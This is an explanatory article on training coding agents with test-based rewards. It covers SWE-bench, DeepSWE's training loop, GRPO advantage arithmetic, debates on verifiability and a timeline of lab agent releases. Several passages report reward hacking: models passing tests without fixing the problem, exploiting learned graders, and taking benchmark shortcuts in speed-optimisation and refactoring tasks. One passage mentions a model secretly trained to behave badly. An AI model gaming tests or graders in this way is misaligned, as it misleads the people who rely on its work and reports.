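# Verifiable rewards in software engineering and the order in which AI labs train agentic skills

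## How a coding agent is trained with tests as the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains AI models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task, the program scores the result without judgement from a person or another AI model, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The method suits mathematics problems with known answers. It also suits software because programmers already write tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check whether it behaves as it should. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI, trace the current wave of such training to o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024.

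AI companies have since used the method to turn language models, which only produce text, into systems that carry out long tasks on their own. They did this earlier and with more effort for software than for most other office work. One explanation is that software already had tests written for it. Another is that programmers were the customers most willing to pay. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the training works, which fixing a single bug is enough to show.

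### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the result, and chooses again until it judges the task done. The program around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also has to condense the record when it grows too long.

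Anthropic's Claude Code runs in a programmer's terminal, where it searches files, edits them and runs tests. In its glossary, Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. OpenAI's Codex does similar work on the user's machine or in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task in the cloud version took between 1 and 30 minutes at launch and ran in an isolated copy of the user's project, and the model behind it, codex-1, was trained with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. Devin, from the start-up Cognition, has its own cloud computer with a terminal, an editor and a browser, and users assign it tasks by chat message.

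### One task, from bug report to weight update

A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, once reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` with an error about a variable that had no value yet. A developer fixed the function and added a test to check that it returns the right expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the case as an example of a good task. It works well as a task because the public record includes a description of the problem, the code before the fix, and a test that distinguishes a working fix from a failed one.

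The environment is the setting in which the model acts during training. Here it is SymPy's repository (the folder of code with its history) at the commit, or saved version, just before the repair. The repository sits inside a container, an isolated software package that also holds the operating system files and libraries the project needs. The task consists of an instruction to reach a goal in that environment and a grader, which assigns the score. In this case, the instruction is the text of the bug report, and the grader is a program that runs the tests.

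The large companies keep their training recipes private, so public projects give the closest view of the process. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) documents one of them in detail. In 2025, researchers from the Agentica project and Together AI trained an agent called DeepSWE, starting from Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model from Alibaba. They had 4,500 tasks of the SymPy kind, but none from SymPy itself, because they wanted to keep projects used in the final evaluation out of the training set. One round of training went as follows.

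1. The system drew 64 tasks and started eight containers for each, 512 in all. The eight containers for a task held identical code.
2. In every container the model received the bug report and four tools, with which it could run a shell command, search the code, view or edit a file, and submit. It then produced a rollout, meaning one complete attempt. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the eight rollouts diverged. One might begin by reproducing the crash while another went straight to the wrong file.
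3. A rollout ended when the model submitted its work or hit a limit, such as 100 steps.
4. The grader ran the selected tests on the changed code. The reward was 1 if every test passed within five minutes and 0 in all other cases, with no partial credit for a near miss.
5. The learning algorithm compared the eight scores for each task and adjusted the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Actions from the better rollouts became a little more probable and actions from the worse ones a little less.

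The researchers ran about 200 such rounds in six days on 64 H100 processors. On the exam, a set of 500 bug reports called SWE-bench Verified, the share the agent fixed in a single try rose from about 23% to 42%. During training, the model learned only from the test results, without examples of successful work by people or stronger models.

### Tests that must start passing and tests that must not stop

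The form of these tasks comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing models). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it touched the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and threw out any change that didn't make at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

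Each task has fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the human repair is applied. For `kernS`, this is the assertion about `(2*x)/(x-1)`. Each task also has pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the repair and must still pass afterwards. They catch patches that remove the crash by breaking something else, such as by deleting the feature that crashed. A submission counts as a solution only if both sets pass. Half of the tasks have 51 or more pass-to-pass tests, which are needed because the codebases are large. The average codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, of which the human repair changed about 33, so most of the work is finding where to make the change.

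The agent cannot see the tests that decide its score. This stops it from writing code to fit them, but it also makes the score depend on how fair the tests are. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue said that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with an exact wording, which the developers had chosen in a later discussion that the agent could not read. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and removed a task if any reviewer found a serious fault. The reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The filter removed 68.3% of the sample, which OpenAI thought was probably too strict. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 33.2% of them, compared with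 16% of the original set, so faulty grading accounted for a good part of the model's apparent failures. Faulty grading does more harm in training than in evaluation, because the model learns to avoid correct solutions.

### Scoring a group of attempts

A reward of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the algorithm how far to move the weights. Passing an easy task is no news, while passing a hard one is. Older methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt was likely to go. The Chinese company DeepSeek replaced it with something cheaper in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), lets the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average score as the yardstick. The score of attempt $i$ relative to its group, known as its advantage, is

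$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that attempt and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread.

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts on the SymPy bug pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each rollout's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm applies a rollout's score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in it, and raises or lowers the probability of those tokens accordingly. It skips tool output, which the model did not write.

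Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a shortcut for the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of $G$ attempts pass. For groups of eight, the formula gives these values:

| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
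| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows matter most in practice. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean, so every difference is zero and the weights do not change. Taken literally, the formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Bay and Yearick prove that the standard deviation also sets the size of the update, which is why an even split between passes and failures changes the model most.

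Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, about two out of three groups of eight attempts will contain only failures. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a now common remedy, which is to discard these groups and draw new tasks until the batch is full. The discarded attempts still cost money, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. In software, each attempt is a long session in a container, so builders of training tasks aim for the right difficulty from the start. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

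Researchers dispute the division by the standard deviation. It gives a lone pass in a group of eight an advantage of 2.65, against 1.00 for a pass in an even split, so training gives more weight to tasks that the agent nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The DeepSWE team dropped the division and compared each attempt with the average of the other seven. In the worked example, a pass then gets +0.86 and a failure −0.29. The ratio is still three to one, and the advantages are still zero when all eight attempts pass or all eight fail.

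### Next-word prediction and human preferences

Language models begin their training with next-word prediction, in which an algorithm raises the probability the model gives to the word that actually came next in existing text. This requires an enormous amount of text, but it needs no grader and the model doesn't have to attempt any tasks. Each example takes one pass through the model, which learns from every word and has no score to inflate. But the model never sees what happens when its output is used. Jain observes that models trained on stored source code learn little about how that code behaves when it runs. DeepSeek similarly argues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model that imitates human reasoning can hardly get better than its examples.

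One large advantage of imitation is that it can use data that has no tests. This let Jimenez and colleagues collect 19,000 pairs of a bug report and its human repair, which they used to train two small models. Each model solved 0.70% of SWE-bench. The result is only weak evidence of how well imitation can work, because the models were weak even for 2023 and had to write each patch in one go without running anything.

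Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Collecting the comparisons is the expensive part. Once the reward model is trained, scoring an attempt takes one pass through it, which is much less work than running the tests on a large codebase. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs and had one of its earlier models judge them instead of people.

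A learned reward is an estimate, so training steers the model towards whatever the estimate overrates. As DeepSeek trained a model against its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage. For mathematics, code and logic, it used only fixed rules, because it had found that models exploited learned graders in this way during large training runs.

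Test results are more robust than a learned grader's scores because they do not depend on how persuasive a patch looks. Tests also apply the same standard as the model changes, whereas learned graders can drift. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), stresses this difference. A model can still pass tests without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking, but it has to find a gap in a particular set of tests to do so.

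Each attempt at a coding task takes a lot of computing. DeepSeek also scored 512 attempts per step when it trained R1-Zero, its model for checkable reasoning problems, but each attempt was a single written answer. DeepSWE's 512 attempts each needed a live copy of a software project, and starting them all together on one machine crashed the program that managed the containers. The team spread them over a cluster with more than 1,000 processor cores. It also cut the time limit for tests from the official benchmark's thirty minutes to five, and accepted that a few correct patches would run out of time. Mechanize, a start-up that builds such tasks, estimates that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training.

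### Why an agent needs a score for the outcome

Companies made useful chatbots without the expense of test-based training. A person can usually read two chatbot answers and say which is better, and the internet holds many good answers to imitate. An agent's work is harder to judge and to imitate. A DeepSWE rollout takes about 40 steps, and to rate it, a reviewer would have to follow the commands, read the patch and finally run the code, which the tests do anyway. Several quite different approaches may lead to a correct repair, so similarity to the human repair is a poor measure of quality. Public repositories store millions of finished repairs but few records of the searching and failed attempts that came before them.

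Small errors also matter more in long tasks. Suppose each of 40 steps carries a 2% risk of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The agent then succeeds 45% of the time (0.98^40). If the risk falls to 0.5%, it succeeds 82% of the time. Somebody rating single steps would barely notice the improvement, but it shows immediately in a score for the outcome. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so errors lower their success rate less than this calculation suggests. A final test also rewards the skill of recovering, which a judge looking for tidy work might mark down.

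The drawback is that the reward gives only one bit of information about thousands of words and dozens of actions, and GRPO gives all of them the same credit. If a rollout fixes the bug by luck amid many aimless actions, each of those actions is reinforced as much as the actions in a purposeful rollout. Jain describes how this could make training collapse. The DeepSWE team ignored every rollout that hit a limit on steps, text or time, so that the model learned only from attempts it ended itself. In a test on a smaller model, training broke down without this filter and kept improving with it. *DeepSeekMath* explored rewarding each step of the reasoning instead, but this requires a learned model to score the steps, which brings back an estimate that training can exploit.

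An agent can also learn by imitating a stronger model. Devstral-Small, a smaller open model than DeepSWE, fixed 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues in single attempts, compared with DeepSWE's 42.2%, and its training included imitating recorded sessions by a stronger proprietary model. Imitation can be quicker when a capable teacher exists, but it doesn't explain how the first teacher learned.

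## What makes a task verifiable, and the argument built on it

The SymPy tests worked as a reward because a program could run them hundreds of times on any patch, and because a patch that passed them did roughly what the person who reported the bug wanted. For training purposes, a task is verifiable to the extent that an automatic procedure can score any attempt with little compute and the score reflects how well the attempt serves the task's purpose. A procedure can be automatic and use little compute but still give high scores to attempts that don't serve that purpose.

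*UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate software through its windows and buttons, puts the minimum into a formula. The designer of a task fixes a starting state $E_0$ and a finished state $E^*$, and writes a verifier $R$ that inspects the state of the environment. The task is usable only if

$$R(E_0) = 0, \qquad R(E^*) = 1$$

For the SymPy bug, this means the grader rejects the old code and accepts the developer's repair. But a bad verifier can satisfy both equations. Suppose an agent has to book a flight for Tuesday and the verifier checks only that a flight was booked. It returns 0 before the agent starts and 1 for the designer's Tuesday booking, but it also returns 1 for a Friday flight. The UI-Mate project therefore adds a second stage, which tests whether each verifier captures the instruction or merely gives the right result on the designer's example.

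The room for such errors varies by field. *What Broke & Why* rates the gap between score and goal as low for mathematics answers and software tests but high for web forms, where a model can collect points by filling in fields or revisiting the review page. A program can score all of these tasks with little compute and get the same result each time.

### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

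The best-known statement of the idea comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, who published *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* in July 2025. Wei starts from the observation that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Other tasks run the opposite way: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable:

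1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a grader can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the grader can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei argues that the law holds because these properties let a model take many learning steps, each with a lot of information. The evidence for the law is weaker than this reasoning. Wei points out that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without those properties would have trouble becoming popular. The sample therefore contains hardly any tasks that are hard to verify, so it cannot show that AI would have learned such tasks more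 slowly.

The fifth property matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Multiplying the factors instantly checks a proposed factorization of a huge number, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how wrong it was, so a model could practise on such numbers indefinitely without getting a signal to learn from. A pass-or-fail reward works for bug fixes because the model sometimes passes. Wei allows for pass-or-fail rewards by averaging the scores over many examples, which gives a smooth measure of progress.

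Andrej Karpathy gave a shorter list in *Verifiability* (November 2025). For a model to practise a task, the environment must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each attempt.

Wei's conditions all concern checking the result, whereas two of Karpathy's concern attempting the task. A sales negotiation meets most of Wei's conditions, since whether the customer signed a contract is objective and takes a second to check. But it fails Karpathy's first condition, because the seller can't restart the negotiation eight times with a customer who remembers the earlier conversations. Training of the kind that produced DeepSWE requires several attempts that start from an identical state.

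Karpathy requires only some automatic reward and sets no standard for whether it is the right one. His examples of verifiable tasks include mathematics, code and the "amount of time spent watching videos". A video site can measure viewing time to the second, but if its goal is to please viewers, viewing time is a noisy measure of success, and the task would do poorly on Wei's fourth condition.

Neither list works as a set of strict requirements. DeepSWE's slow, pass-or-fail tests fell short of Wei's second and fifth conditions, yet the agent learned from them. Both lists also omit the model's current ability, which matters because a model learns nothing from tasks it always or never passes. A perfectly verifiable task can therefore be ideal for training next year's model even if it is too hard to be of any use in training this year's.

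### Properties that people confuse with verifiability

Software also has properties that are distinct from verifiability. It is easy to describe precisely, it is fully digital, it has plenty of training data, and its users can often see whether it works.

Karpathy argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could spell out its steps, as with typing or bookkeeping, because a programmer had to write the procedure down. Training a model requires only a way to recognize a good result. Nobody can list the steps for finding an arbitrary bug in SymPy, but a test can check whether the function has been repaired. A diet is the reverse case, since a cook can specify it to the gram but can't quickly check its effects.

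Some digital work can't be checked automatically. For example, no compiler can reject an essay for being dull. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) tried to measure such differences across the American economy. They had language models rate how feasible it would be to train an AI with reinforcement learning on each of 17,951 work tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations. Tasks that require a body received zero, and the rest received scores on eight dimensions, including how a grader could verify the result, how easily a computer could simulate the setting, and whether software tools gave access to the work. Access to tools was among the highest-scoring dimensions and verification among the lowest. Musicians and chief executives ranked high on an older index of exposure to language models but low on this one, partly because people judge their output subjectively.

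A large supply of examples helps a model imitate, but it doesn't provide a way to score the model's attempts. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI learned coding early partly because public code is the work itself, while for most occupations the internet holds only descriptions and advice. The internet is also full of finished stories, but no program can tell whether a new one is any good. By contrast, the training environments in *RLVE* (2025) need no human examples. They use one program to generate endless problems, such as lists of numbers to sort, and another to check the answers. Software has both examples and checks, so either could explain its early lead.

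A task may also be easier to verify for the person who trains a model than for the person who uses it. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post, describes answer keys and hidden tests as privileged information, which the trainer has and the user lacks. Checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with the key, but without the key it can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. Similarly, a model trained on bugs with hidden tests is then used by programmers who have no such tests for the new code they ask for. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, says the consequence for companies is that AI now writes code faster than people can review it.

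Software can also be much easier for a user to check than for a developer to build. One of Wei's examples is a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But that check isn't automatic, and a trainer who needs a million verdicts can't hire a person for each one.

### Degrees of verifiability, and work done in advance

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into three groups. In fully verifiable tasks, the question determines a single correct answer. Ideally verifiable tasks resemble NP problems, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly even if finding one may take a very long time. In unverifiable tasks, reasonable judges disagree, and the paper proves that no grader with fixed verdicts can then be right every time. Many real tasks belong to more than one group. For example,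 programmers will agree on whether a function returns the right number but argue about whether its code is readable.

Preparation can make a task easier to verify. Checking someone's program by reading it is tedious, as Wei observes, but a good set of test cases quickly shows whether it is correct. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may be missing from the list.

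Programmers had done much of this preparation for their own reasons, such as to notice if a repaired bug returned. A bug like the one in `kernS` would be no harder to fix in a project without tests, but an agent could not train on it until somebody wrote a check. Software is therefore verifiable partly because many checks already exist. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI*, a reply to Karpathy, warns against assuming that the remaining checks will be easy to build, since verification might be harder than training the models.

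### Which software work a program can grade

Software engineers do more than fix bugs, and their tasks range from ones a program can grade almost completely to ones it can barely grade.

| Work | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that has a failing test | The test now passes and the older tests still pass | Faults that no test covers |
| Speeding up a program | Running time, and the older tests | Whether the gain is real in normal use |
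| Building an interface | Whether it loads and responds, and how closely it matches a given design | Whether it looks good and feels right |
| Restructuring code | Unchanged behaviour, and the removal of specified patterns | Whether the new structure is better |
| Choosing an architecture | Very little at the time of the decision | How well the design copes with later changes |
| Deciding what to build | Nothing until people use it | Whether it was worth building |

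Speeding up a program is harder to grade than it first appears. Running time gives the continuous score that Wei asks for, which seems to make grading even easier than for a bug fix, but that score is easy to game. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) contains 498 such tasks from nine Python projects. It compares the agent's speedup with an expert's and requires the same unit tests to pass. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that some of the largest gains came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark, and concluded that raw speedup is unsafe as a score. Its own grading adds hidden correctness tests, a check that the speedup is reproducible, and an audit of the agent's actions. A finer-grained score gives the model more to learn from, but it also rewards each further gain from cheating.

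Interfaces are harder to verify because a web page can run without errors while its text overlaps and its animations stutter. *ReLook* (2025) calls unit tests "pixel-blind" and instead uses a model that looks at screenshots as the grader. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) tested how well such graders agree with people, using 671 web development tasks and eight models. A judging model with a written list of criteria ranked the eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. The ranking may be enough for a leaderboard, but training depends on comparing individual attempts.

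*WebCoder* (2026) trained an agent on this kind of work and measured how consistent its judge's scores were. The judge rated each screenshot on a five-step scale, from broken to excellent, for several qualities such as layout and content. When it graded the same screenshot repeatedly, the total score had a standard deviation of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That variation is small compared with the difference between a good page and a broken one, but among eight attempts of similar quality it could determine which ones the training reinforces. For tasks where the agent had to copy an existing page, *WebCoder* added a program that compared pixels, which again requires having the answer in advance.

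Refactoring means changing how a program is organized without changing what it does. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent that leaves the program alone passes all the ordinary tests, so the grader also has to check that the change took place. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) compared the two checks in 520 runs in which agents migrated code. The checks disagreed in more than half of the runs. In 30 runs the code passed its behavioural tests but failed an audit of the migration, and in 252 it passed the audit but failed the tests. The project later built a generator of training tasks that looks at how a human programmer restructured the code and derives tests for the new names, definitions and imports.

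This works when somebody has already decided what the new structure should be. For *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) collected 100 large refactorings from public projects and wrote rules to detect the patterns that the human developers had removed or introduced. The best agent scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, but no agent reached 8% when given only a general area to improve. The second figure somewhat understates the agents' ability, because an agent that found a different but equally good improvement would also score badly. That explains only part of the low scores, since Thillen and colleagues also saw agents take shortcuts and make changes that were too small. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses written criteria to assess what tests miss, and its refactoring tasks average about 18 tests and 17 such criteria each.

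Nobody can test an architecture (the division of a system into parts) on the day it is chosen. Some benchmarks ask easier questions. *SAKE* (2026) poses 2,154 multiple-choice questions about architecture, which a program can mark, but it does not measure open-ended decisions about a real system. *SWE-Manager* (2026) has a model choose among proposals for resolving an issue, so that a grader can compare its choice with a known good one. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) instead makes agents extend their own programs repeatedly, so that a poor early design causes trouble later. This is a fair test of design, but it is slow, and a failure doesn't show which decision caused it.

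Deciding what to build comes before any of these checks. One practitioner interviewed in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) thought that defining requirements should be the same as defining the evaluation criteria. If so, whoever decides what to build is writing the grader, and no earlier grader exists to check that decision. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) observes that the most advanced attempts at fully automatic development avoided this problem by copying an existing application or starting from a complete formal specification. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that working programmers saw a similar limit. Among those who brought up business logic or specialist knowledge, 15 considered agents unsuitable and 2 considered them suitable.

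### The argument and its weak points

The explanation that starts from verifiability is a chain of five steps:

1. Models learn agentic skills, such as exploring, planning and recovering from errors, mainly through reinforcement learning.
2. Reinforcement learning needs cheap and reliable scores for a very large number of attempts.
3. Software supplies such scores more cheaply than other kinds of work.
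4. AI labs therefore train agency in software first.
5. The agency that results stops where the checks stop.

The fourth step follows from the first three only if labs choose what to train by cost alone. The fifth also requires that skills learned on checkable tasks do not carry over to other tasks.

Critics of the first step doubt that reinforcement learning teaches much. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several celebrated gains shrank once the trained and untrained models had the same computing budget, which suggests that training partly sharpened abilities the model already had. The analysis covered mathematics, code and structured questions, so it may not apply to agents. Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken discussed the objection with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a May 2025 interview, *Is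 RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Douglas replied that such studies probably used little reinforcement learning compared with earlier training, and that Go programs had used the method to learn things no human knew. Bricken added that real tasks allow so many possible actions that making the sensible ones likely is itself the achievement. This is a strong reply for agents, because an agent that could fix a bug once in a hundred tries and now fixes it half the time has become useful, whether or not it learned anything new.

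Chatbots are a counterexample to the second step, since companies trained them with reinforcement learning on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the two kinds of reward as complementary, with human feedback still necessary for subjective tasks. Defenders of the argument can point to the low cost of automatic checks. According to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), a check costs a fraction of a cent and takes milliseconds, which makes millions of attempts affordable. Those figures may be right for a mathematics answer, but they are far too low for an agent that works in a large codebase and then waits minutes for its tests. The reliability of automatic checks is a better defence. Douglas noted that people judge answers poorly and tend, for instance, to be swayed by length.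 He also thought that models could apply a marking scheme if an ordinary person could, and cited work by OpenAI in which models graded medical answers against doctors' criteria. The second step therefore requires a trustworthy and affordable score, which need not come from a program.

The third step is more plausible as a claim about which checks were already available than as a claim that software is uniquely checkable by nature. In the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, computer and mathematical occupations have the highest average of any group, at 56.1 out of 100, but office and administrative work is close behind at 53.2. The ten highest-ranked individual occupations include data entry keyers, payroll clerks and tax preparers, but no software developers. The index relies on ratings by language models, and verification is only one of its eight dimensions, so it hardly refutes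 the claim that software is uniquely checkable, but it does cast doubt on it. Payroll follows rules at least as strict as those of a Python library. However, software had thousands of public projects with working tests, and there was no comparable public archive of payroll work with known answers.

When Patel asked why AI had improved so much more at software engineering than at everything else, Douglas answered, "In part, because software engineering is very verifiable." Code either compiles or doesn't, and its tests either pass or fail, while an essay has no comparable check. Later in the conversation, Douglas gave other reasons that all weaken the fourth step. Coding was "immensely valuable right now", so it made sense for short-staffed labs to put the next person on coding rather than computer use, which means operating ordinary programs by screen, mouse and keyboard. Researchers also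 liked to work on abilities they respected in themselves, such as competitive mathematics, and cared less about spreadsheets. He thought computer use was only slightly harder than code to turn into a training loop. If so, a small difference in verifiability would have to explain a large difference in effort, unless something else contributed. Douglas would change his mind if software ended up dramatically ahead of computer use, which he didn't expect. In that case, he said, perhaps everyone had simply concentrated on the most valuable field.

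On the fifth step, Bricken described a version of Claude that investigates other models. Researchers had secretly trained a model to behave badly, and this agent found the hidden behaviour by using tools to look inside the model and by forming and testing hypotheses. Douglas said nobody had used reinforcement learning to train Claude for such investigations, and he took its success as a sign of generalization from other training. This is one case, reported by employees of the company that made Claude, and the work draws heavily on programming. It is still evidence against the claim that agentic skill extends only to tasks that can be checked. Karpathy's own position is more moderate. He holds that unverifiable skills have to come from generalization or from weaker methods such as imitation, and that they lag behind.

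Reed defends something closer to the strict version. He holds that models get good at what they can practise, and that most fields lack the record of real attempts and results that practice requires. He thinks simulation won't supply that record because some of the necessary information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until a product reaches its market. Douglas and Bricken give "make money on the internet" as an example of a broad future task. The result is very easy to measure, so even the decision about what to build eventually gets a score. But the score may take months to arrive, other people's money is at stake, and no one can reset the market for a second attempt.

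### Three claims to test separately

People who say that verifiability explains the rise of coding agents may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The necessity claim, that labs cannot train a skill without a verifiable reward, is false, because one skill trained by imitation, human preference or a judging model is enough to refute it. Labs used human preferences to shape how chatbots talk, and WebCoder's agent learned partly from a model that judged screenshots. It is still an open question whether a weaker version is true, that long and difficult agentic work needs automatic checks before it becomes reliable.

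The claim about order is that labs trained skills in roughly the sequence in which checks for them became available and affordable. Testing it requires knowing when each check first existed, when training began, and when the skill appeared. Fields that were easy to check but came late are the hardest to explain. The claim must also explain the sequence better than the simpler theory that labs first trained the skills customers would pay for, which predicts much the same order in software.

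The reach claim is that an agent trained on checkable tasks will not be good at uncheckable ones. Dates are not evidence for or against it. Testing it means training a model on checkable tasks and measuring it on uncheckable ones, with the results judged by people or against some other independent standard.

Either the order claim or the reach claim could be true without the other. Only the order claim would be true if labs started with software because the tests were there, then found that the agents could also plan a research project. Only the reach claim would be true if labs picked software for the money and ended up with agents that are competent only at tasks that have tests.

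## The order in which labs trained agentic skills

Testing the claim about order requires knowing when labs trained each skill, but companies mostly publish product release dates. Training can begin years before a release, and in at least one case most of it seems to have happened afterwards. Interviews with the people who built these systems fill in part of the history, which starts with school mathematics.

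### From contest problems to office work

When Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022, he worked on a team that taught language models to solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* traces the company's agents back to that team. In 2023, OpenAI combined language models with reinforcement learning and gave them more computing time for each answer, and the models began to detect their own mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI then set up a group called "Agents" to develop the method. The group's work contributed to o1, which came out in autumn 2024.

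Hanson Wang, who helped train codex-1, recalls in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Codex Team* that OpenAI promoted o1 for its results in mathematics and programming contests. Contest problems come with known answers or test cases, so they can be graded automatically. Other labs began with the same two fields. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) observed in *SWE-RL* that DeepSeek-R1 and the work that followed it had mostly applied reinforcement learning to contest programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI's interviewees also put those fields first.

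Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describe their project as the first to scale this kind of training to real software engineering. It was one of the first attempts to move from contests to real repositories. A simple rule scored how closely the model's patch resembled the one the repository's developers had written, without running any tests. This takes far less computation than running a test suite in a container, but it gives a lower score to a correct repair that looks different.

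The table lists the main systems by release date. "Not given" means that the company's announcement or safety report does not describe the grader.

| Released | System | Skills it was meant to have | Grader during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Contest mathematics and programming | Correctness; details not given |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Control of a browser or desktop | Not given; people also demonstrated tasks |
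| February 2025 | Deep Research (OpenAI) | Web research | A model, using known answers or rubrics |
| February 2025 | SWE-RL (Meta) | Repair of real repositories | Similarity to the developers' patch |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Code (Anthropic) | Coding, including work in a terminal | Not given |
| May 2025 | codex-1 (OpenAI) | Repository and terminal work | Apparently tests; grader for style not given |
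| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Browser, terminal, slides and spreadsheets | Correct and efficient completion; method not given |
| October 2025 | SWE-grep (Cognition) | Finding the relevant files in a codebase | Overlap with a known list of files |
| October 2025 | SWE-1.5 (Cognition) | Whole software tasks | Tests, rubrics and an agent that tries out the result |

In the table, contest problems come first and office work comes late, as the claim about training order predicts. Operator and Deep Research look out of place because shopping and open-ended research are harder to score than bug fixes. The table leaves out Devin, which Cognition launched in March 2024 without describing any training.

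### Devin

In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (March 2024) described Devin as a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions, and reported that it had completed paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork. The main evidence was its score on SWE-bench, where it resolved 13.86% of the issues. The best earlier system that had to find the right files itself had resolved 1.96%.

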